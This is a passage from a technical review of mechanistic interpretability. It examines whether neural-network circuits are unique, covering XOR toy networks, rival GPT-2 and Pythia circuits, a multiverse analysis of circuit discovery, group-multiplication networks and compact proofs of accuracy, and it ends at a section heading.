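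Many interventions provide strong evidence that these heads contribute substantially to GPT-2 small's choice of the right name in sentences built from these templates, and later work has mostly added to that evidence. The circuit does not explain why the model sometimes chooses the wrong name in the same kind of sentence, and its high faithfulness score did not reveal this gap.

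## Many different circuits that pass the same test

Wang and colleagues showed that one set of 26 heads can account for most of GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification. Other sets might pass the same tests, but nobody can try them all, because the network's graph has 32,491 edges in the form that most recent studies use, and every subset of those edges is a possible circuit. Researchers have therefore started with networks of a few neurons, where they can list all the subcircuits, and then checked whether several circuits also pass the same test in language models.

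### Two circuits for XOR in one network

The standard exercise is XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network has inputs x and y and four neurons:

- a = max(0, x − y)
- b = max(0, y − x)
- c = max(0, x + y)
- d = max(0, x + y − 1)

It outputs 1 if the total a + b + c − 2d is above 0.5, and otherwise 0.

| x, y | a | b | c | d | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
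| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons a and b can compute XOR without the other two, because a + b is the difference between the inputs. Neurons c and d can also compute it alone: c adds the inputs, and −2d cancels the sum when both are 1. With every neuron outside the circuit set to 0, six of the 16 subsets of neurons give the right output on all four inputs. The difference circuit (a and b) and the sum circuit (c and d) are the smallest, with two neurons each, so we cannot choose between them by size.

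If researchers also test values other than 0 and 1, the ranking of the circuits depends on which inputs they pick. At (0, 10), the network and the difference circuit output 1, while the sum circuit outputs 0. At (0.5, 0.5), the network and the sum circuit output 1, while the difference circuit outputs 0. XOR is not defined for either input, so there is no good reason to give one more weight. Wider tests may also fail to separate the candidates at all, as with the interchangeable nodes A and B in the earlier toy network.

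Interventions distinguish the sum circuit from the difference circuit, which tie on the four original inputs. Each test uses one of those inputs, replaces one neuron's value with the value it has on any of the four, and compares the network's output with each circuit's. Of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tests, the sum circuit matches the network on 58 and the difference circuit on 50. Only the whole network passes all 64, because it uses both routes. For example, if the input is (1, 0) and a is set to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of c, while the difference circuit outputs 0.

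The copied values should be ones the neuron normally takes. Setting d to 10, when it never exceeds 1 on the four inputs, forces the network's output to 0 every time. Any circuit for XOR that leaves out d then fails, however well it describes how the network normally works.

### Counting the explanations of a trained network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carried out exhaustive searches of this kind on trained networks. They distinguish two ways of explaining a network. Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute. Others begin with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that hold its intermediate values. Each approach yields a location and an algorithm, and either of these could fail to be unique. In a single network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons, all four failures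 occurred:

- 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly when run without the rest of the network.
- Each of these circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron.
- Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted the network perfectly, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1.
- The two algorithms fitted in 159 different ways in total, so even a chosen algorithm had no single location.

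In total, this one tiny network has 45,702 explanations, nearly all of which come from the second item on the list. Neuron c in the example above shows why there are so many. It takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Someone who reads every value above 0.5 as a 1 will conclude that c computes OR, but with a threshold of 1.5 they will conclude that it computes AND. The gates assigned to later neurons have to be consistent with this choice, which still leaves many possible combinations.

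It is debatable whether two interpretations of the same neuron are rival claims about the network, since people who hold either one would agree on the neuron's activations. The other counts do not depend on such interpretations. The result for the two algorithms is the most serious, because interchange interventions test intermediate steps, and here they did not single out one algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

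Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the full network. But these circuits differ only in a handful of neurons near the output, so the count does not show that the network could recognise digits in thousands of substantially different ways.

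Defenders of circuit research can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, comparing it to physicists' acceptance of two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities. This is a good defence of claims about prediction and control, but it doesn't show which steps the network takes or that the network has no other route to the same answer.

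### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task, using a method that learns which edges to keep. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the indirect object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, or 4.1%.

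The penalty was not essential. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Eight other tasks gave similar results.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is a meaningful, causally relevant way of doing the task, but only one of many. They argue that these circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads in self-repair, which take over after damage. Their measurements leave room for doubt about this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with most of the rest of the network, but the remaining network picks the right name only 46% of the time. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

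The smallest circuit they found raises the same doubt. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of one head, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. With nothing reaching its query or key, the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, and so lowers the logit of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once. That would give the right answer by a shortcut quite unlike the copying that Wang and colleagues traced in the intact network.

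A stricter test leaves fewer competing circuits. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, one of the automated methods from the previous section, to compare two goals for the search. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the network's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34.0%, which is still far from a single circuit. The increase agrees with the formal definition of a surrogate, under which fewer explanations fit equally well when the questions are more demanding.

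Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, rival circuits must exist. Suppose each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of the right answer. Two edges that contribute 1 and 4 then give the same total as two that contribute 2 and 3. Thirty edges have more than a billion subsets, so many of them will have nearly the same total. Small differences in the total don't change the answer as long as the right answer wins by some margin. Many subsets of edges would therefore suffice, but the proof does not establish which of them the network relies on.

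### A multiverse of analyses

If many circuits pass, the one that researchers publish depends on how they searched. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters for a practical use of circuits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system", and a provider might base part of that filing on a circuit. That part would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same system, would have filed something incompatible.

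Mahale's study borrows a design from psychology called a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis instead of choosing one. It uses GPT-2 small and the indirect object task and varies seven choices:

- the method for discovering the circuit;
- the ablation method;
- the sentences that supply replacement activations;
- the metric for scoring circuits;
- the score a circuit must reach, which determines its size;
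- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selects the prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale set the plan before running it. One discovery method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit reached the required score in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed rule, written as ordinary code, then turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation. The main version reports whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, which depends on how many parts it uses. Mahale's flip rate F is the probability that two randomly chosen settings lead to different statements:

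F = 1 − [sum over statements c of n_c(n_c − 1)] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Here n_c is the number of settings that lead to statement c, and N is the total number of settings. Suppose ten analysts study a network, and five report early layers, three late layers and two middle layers. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. This means that two of these analysts picked at random would disagree about 69% of the time.

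In the real data the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the settings, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, from 28.5%. Mahale proposes filing a statement only if the great majority of defensible settings lead to it, and even the loosest threshold considered, 80%, is far above 41.1%. Standardising the metric would lower the flip rate more than standardising any other single choice, but only to 59.4%.

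The circuits had even less in common than the statements, with a median overlap of 4% between pairs. Much of this is because their sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit can't overlap by more than 0.1% with a 10,000-edge one, even if the larger circuit contains all 10 edges. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller in about 47% of pairs. That alone limits their overlap to 4%, so the median is a poor guide to how similar two circuits of the same size would be.

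Mahale reports that comparing only circuits of the same size reduces the flip rate from 73.2% to 27.5%. Random sets of edges of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the discovered circuits carry information about the network. The 27.5% average includes circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which all led to the same statement. At sizes up to 2,000 edges, where a circuit might be small enough to explain something, flip rates ranged from 34% to 58%.

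The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on another model. A further weakness is that the study discarded 52.3% of its settings, very unevenly across the four metrics. Three metrics lost between 63% and 78% of their settings. The fourth, comprehensiveness, lost almost none, so it accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. Comprehensiveness usually measures necessity, and a set of edges can score well on that without being sufficient for the task.

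### Different edges, same computation

All these comparisons treat a difference in edges as a difference in explanation, which may be a mistake. The amount of overlap also depends on what researchers count. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in mathematical proofs. The circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections. They overlapped much more when compared by their ten highest-scoring heads, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between heads at random.

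In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. They studied five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then sees the first five again and should predict the target. The researchers used five sets of prompts, four with words from different frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and one with a mixture. They ran three searches for each set and model, which gave 75 circuits.

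Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one frequency band's circuit gave other bands most of the gain they gave their own, even though the circuits looked specialised. Average overlap between circuits ranged from 37% to 79%, depending on the model, and circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands. To measure the gain, they started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and tested accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Across the five models, this share ranged from 81% to 97%.

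Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The team calls this pattern phantom specialisation, meaning that slight differences in the input determine which of several interchangeable edges the search selects. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits with different edges transferred well between bands.

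To check whether their transfer test could distinguish different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. Depending on the first token of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or look up an answer memorised in training. In six of the trained models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and lookup on MLPs. In these six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The transfer test can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

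The team's evidence about intermediate steps is weaker. They swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. But they made these swaps in the whole network rather than in the circuits, and the figure comes from late layers, where the stream may already hold the answer. If it does, swapping it would change the output no matter how the network computed the answer.

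### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale rejects phantom specialisation for the indirect object circuits. If the circuits were interchangeable, they would succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but that is barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

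Bayat Makou and colleagues report much higher agreement, 78% to 93% in the four models above 70 million parameters. But their circuits were also much more accurate, and accurate circuits often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples. The circuits in these four models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, which would produce agreement of roughly 79% to 92% by chance. The reported agreement is almost the same, so it doesn't show that the circuits make the same errors, and the two studies may not conflict on this point.

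The other differences come mainly from what each study varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words in the prompts. This gave circuits of similar size, nearly all of which retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the search method, and a third of the resulting circuits had only 10 edges. Circuits of that size were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing between two names. Comparing a circuit that does the task with one that doesn't cannot show whether two working circuits share a mechanism. Mahale's largest circuits are a better test because they were about 95% accurate, and their errors still seemed unrelated, with kappa below 0.05.

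To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need circuits found with different settings in the same model, with similar sizes and similar accuracy on the same task. They could then make the same change to a part the circuits share, such as replacing a head's activations with those from another sentence, and compare the outputs of each circuit and the full network. If the outputs matched across many such changes, including in their errors, that would be good evidence that the circuits take the same steps. Neither study reports this comparison or settles whether the network itself has several independent routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are compatible with several routes, but that only ablating several circuits in a targeted way could establish this.

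*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers another possible measure of sameness, which compares two models without stating what algorithm either one uses. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. If both models use the same algorithm, a model's internal representations should resemble those of its own variants no more closely than they resemble the other model's. The score is near 1 when the two models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly different.

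The method was tested on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number exactly once. The four that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and 0.01 when compared with the two that count. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.73 and 0.92 within their families but 0.13 between them, in line with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method could in principle compare two circuits in one network. However, making the variants requires knowing which parts of the network lie outside the circuit, and those parts differ between rival circuits.

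### Groups of neurons and the model's confidence

It is easier to check whether a circuit is unique when it has few parts. The interpretability company Goodfire published an example in which removing 18 neurons from a Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models to test how much of such a group is necessary. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

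Each question required two steps. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. After the replacement, a Qwen model preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) on 10 of 11 questions, a Llama model on 10 of 11 and a Gemma model on 8 of 10. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

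A few of the neurons were usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Yavuz also looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons but could each change the answer. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

These alternatives were common when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the logit difference between the right answer and the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

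Simple arithmetic would produce a pattern like this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 8, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. The neurons' effects did roughly add up, although subsets tended to have somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. So whether a group looks unique may depend more on how close the answer was to changing than on how the network organises its computation.

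In another experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a small Qwen model reduced its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values whichever city the question was about, so setting them to zero had mainly removed a constant that the model relies on.

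The search for alternatives covered only the 12 neurons selected for each question. In the confident cases where it found no separate subsets, neurons elsewhere in the model might still change the answer.

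## Group multiplication networks and explanations checked by proof

Most of the tests described so far score a circuit on a sample of inputs, using an ablation method that the researchers choose. When a task has few enough possible inputs, researchers can instead prove a minimum accuracy for the network across all of them. An accurate explanation of the network should reduce the computation such a proof requires, so the proof also tests the explanation. This approach helped resolve a dispute about small networks that multiply the elements of a group.

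A group is, roughly, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every combination can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects are called permutations, and they form a group known as S5. Multiplying permutations x and y means carrying out y and then x, and the result is again one of the 120. The order matters, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible multiplication problems.

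The networks in the dispute have a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has one number for each left permutation and one for each right permutation. It adds the two numbers for the current input and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with 0. The output weights turn the neurons' activations into a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. Such networks typically memorise the training examples first and become accurate on the remaining pairs much later.

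### Two accounts of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. S5 has seven basic representations, called irreducible, from which all the others can be built. The "sign" representation uses only the numbers 1 and −1, and the "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

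1. Look up the matrices for x and y.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the product xy.
3. For each candidate answer z, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of z and add up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the trace, is largest when z equals xy.

In the network the team studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from these two sets of matrices. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign representation, and two were always off. When the team removed the part of the activations that matched the standard matrix of xy, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while random guessing gives about 4.8. Removing what the algorithm treats as noise did not hurt performance.

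The second step was the weak point. The matrix for xy accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, most of which followed the matrices for x and y separately. Chughtai and colleagues did not fully work out how ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group. A subgroup divides the whole group into equal blocks called cosets. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects leave the fifth object in place. These 24 form a subgroup with five cosets, one for each place the fifth object can end up. They noticed that a neuron's input numbers were almost constant within each coset of some subgroup, and argued that the network computes which cosets contain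 the product and finds the answer from their overlap.

More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks, trained on permutations of five or six objects, showed some concentration on cosets. Removing the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks trained on S5. The team also made changes whose effects the coset account predicts. Reversing the sign of both inputs to every neuron left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information that ReLU discards, lowered the loss. Apart from the sign representation, the team found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices.

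The two accounts predict nearly the same logits, so both could look right, and logits alone cannot distinguish them. For the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. Step 3 of the matrix algorithm therefore counts the objects that z and xy send to the same place and subtracts one. Counting the cosets of the form "object j goes to place i" that contain both z and xy gives the same number without the subtraction.

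### An account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of the standard representation move five evenly spaced vectors onto one another, just as the permutations move five objects. Each neuron in this part of the network corresponds to a pair of these vectors. The formulas reduce to a procedure that one can follow without matrices, in which each of 25 neurons tests whether the product sends a particular object j to a particular place i:

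1. Give each of the five places a number, which is the same for all 25 neurons. An example from Stander and colleagues uses 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.
2. Permutation y sends object j to some place. The neuron's right input is minus the number of that place.
3. Permutation x moves the contents of exactly one place to place i. The neuron's left input is the number of that place.
4. If the two places are the same, the product sends j to i, and the inputs cancel. If they differ, the sum is positive or negative, and the neuron is active when it is positive.
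5. An active neuron lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that send j to i. It raises the other 96 logits by a quarter as much.

No active neuron lowers the logit of the correct answer, because a neuron is active only if the product does *not* send j to i. Every wrong answer has its logit lowered by at least one neuron. If each active neuron lowers logits by exactly its activation, the five numbers above give the correct answer a logit of 10 and the best wrong answer a logit of 7.5. These two values are the same for all 14,400 inputs, because changing the input only rearranges the same activations among the 25 neurons.

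In this procedure each neuron's inputs are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, and belong to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has the form they describe. Neither earlier account explained how the neurons work together. Stander and colleagues' coset account allows each neuron to use different numbers, in which case a wrong answer might not score far enough below the right one. Chughtai and colleagues' matrix account includes a multiplication step that the neurons never need to carry out explicitly.

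The new account also explains a puzzling finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the other representation needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, have since proved part of this picture for any finite group. They analyse an idealised form of training on the complete multiplication table, in networks that square each neuron's sum instead of applying ReLU. From almost every random starting point, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, and two vectors specify its weights within that representation. Wu and colleagues' formulas have this two-vector form. However, the theorem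 does not prove that training produces the finite sets of vectors that give rise to cosets, or directly cover the ReLU networks in the dispute. Cosets may also matter beyond permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports approximate cosets in networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division.

Both original papers had passed peer review, as *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) notes in arguing for better checks. Interventions had not settled the matter either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and the results went in the same direction as before. Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test.

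### How an explanation shortens a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test on an easier task. A transformer with one attention head and no MLP reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The team trained 151 such networks, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. In their explanation, the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to.

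They turn an explanation into a guarantee as follows:

1. Write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a percentage.
2. Prove mathematically that this percentage can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
3. Run the program on the trained network. The mathematical argument and the record of the run together prove that the network is at least that accurate.
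4. Use the number of arithmetic operations in the run as the length of the proof.

The simplest program tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation but takes the most computation. A program that always returns 0% takes almost no computation and is never wrong, because accuracy can't be lower than that. An explanation is useful if it lets a program skip cases and still return a high percentage. For any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the program has to assume the values that would lower accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is bad, though it may be weak or take a lot of computation.

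For the largest-number task, they first prove that the network handles a sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler sequences correctly, each with at most three distinct numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. To get below cubic growth, they use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The program can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

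| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The quality of the explanation also affected the strength of the guarantee. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone.

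But a guarantee also depends on how well the researchers write the proof. The refinement in the table applies to sums in which two terms share a variable. A program that finds the worst case of each term separately may give the shared variable a different value in each term, which cannot happen in the network. Moving part of one term into the other reduces this error and doubles the guarantee without any new discovery about the network.

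### The bounds for group multiplication

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S5. Their program uses the explanation to label each neuron, then builds an ideal version of the network that follows the explanation exactly. Changing the input only rearranges the ideal network's activations, so the program needs just one input to find the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one. For each of the 14,400 inputs, it then calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever that limit is too small to overturn the margin, the real network must be right.

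This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The speedup is modest because S5 is small, but it should grow in proportion to the size of the group. All the networks were perfectly accurate, but the average guarantee was 50.4%. Forty-five networks had guarantees of at least 95%, while about half had guarantees near zero. A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

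Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many networks did not fit their explanation. In some, the numbers that all neurons should share varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some of the required pairs had no neuron. The 55 networks without either problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%. They account for 50.4 percentage points of the average over all 100 networks, so the other 45 contributed almost nothing to it. The 91.7% is somewhat inflated because the team looked for these problems after seeing the guarantees. But the networks with varying numbers also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests a real difference in what they had learned. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported, so without the proofs the team might have thought it understood all of them.

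The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence because Wu and colleagues wrote that program themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have made its worst-case assumptions too harsh. The score also doesn't reflect that the coset account is partly true. A strong guarantee that takes little compute to check is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof.

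A strong guarantee covers every input in the stated domain and does not depend on an ablation method. In the S5 networks, it also shows that an ideal network, built neuron by neuron from the explanation, stays close to the real one on the inputs it covers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. A strong guarantee does not show that an explanation is unique, since a different one might give an equally strong guarantee with the same amount of computation. A bound on accuracy also gives no credit for reproducing a network's mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues showed the indirect object circuit fails to do. This limitation does not matter for S5 networks that make no mistakes, but it would for a language model.

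### Why the proofs do not yet reach language models

In the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, the matrix that controls attention is a product of four others. Approximating this product directly gave a small error. When they approximated each of the four matrices separately and assumed that the errors compounded in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was still small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel, and suggest that future researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

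*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports an attempt to automate the proofs for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer, with a limit on the error at each step:

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error

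K is the most the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers. The resulting guarantees are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, while the proof treats one feature as dominant and the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies only 30% of the total input from features. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error. The larger share makes the surrogate easier to use in a proof, but even the improved surrogate does not give a useful guarantee for the full model.

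### Circuits with certificates

Other work has a narrower goal than explaining the whole network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the network's throughout a small region around each input, not just at the inputs they tried. They run the network and the circuit side by side on the same input, and use verification software to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in the region. They remove a part from the circuit only if this proof still succeeds without it.

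They compared the results with circuits that the same search found when it used ordinary sampled tests. The networks were small image classifiers, and each search produced 100 circuits. All the proved circuits hold throughout the region by construction.

| Images | Average parts, sampled search | Average parts, proved search | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average time, proved search |
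|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Aircraft camera (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The sampled searches took less than a second on average, and most of the circuits they found failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits needed only a few more parts. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against every ablation value in a range. Of the circuits they found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% passed that test, depending on the dataset and method.

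They also address the problem that Niels and Iván raised, in which a circuit passes as minimal although two of its parts could be removed together. If adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful, then removing parts one at a time leads to a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. They prove that certifying inputs and ablation values together meets this condition if the range of ablation values is wide enough. A network can still have more than one such circuit. In a toy network from the paper, one node computes the output alone, a pair of other nodes also computes it, and neither circuit contains a removable part.

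Verification software cannot yet handle large models. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reach GPT-2 small and standard image networks by proving something different: that the circuit would stay the same if someone slightly changed the examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, rerun the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. Parts that almost every run includes go into the circuit, and parts with inconsistent results stay out. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, the guarantee covers this many added, removed or replaced examples, rounded down:

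log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. With larger datasets it covers more, up to 59 in the experiments. On the indirect object task, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges and chose the right name every time, while the ordinary search needed 30%. The guarantee partly addresses the instability that Mahale measured, since it covers changes to the examples but not the other choices in that study.

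Anani and colleagues conclude that their circuits provably reflect the concept instead of accidents of the dataset. Their stability theorem does not prove this, since a search that always returned the same irrelevant circuit would be perfectly stable. Their accuracy figures for images do not prove it either. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy and the full network 7%, so the circuits cannot be reproducing what the network does with those photographs. The team also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

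## Simplified models outside the data they were fitted to

Anani and colleagues' image circuits were right 95% of the time on ordinary photographs like those used to find the circuits, while the full network was right 78% of the time. The circuits' lead was much larger on difficult photographs, so they resembled the network much less on new kinds of input. This matters because people often want to use an explanation to predict what a network will do in situations nobody has tried. Researchers test whether a surrogate still matches the network on new inputs by fitting it on one kind of input and comparing the two on another. They have done this with compressed models, circuits, and one language model standing in for another.

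### Balanced brackets and computer code

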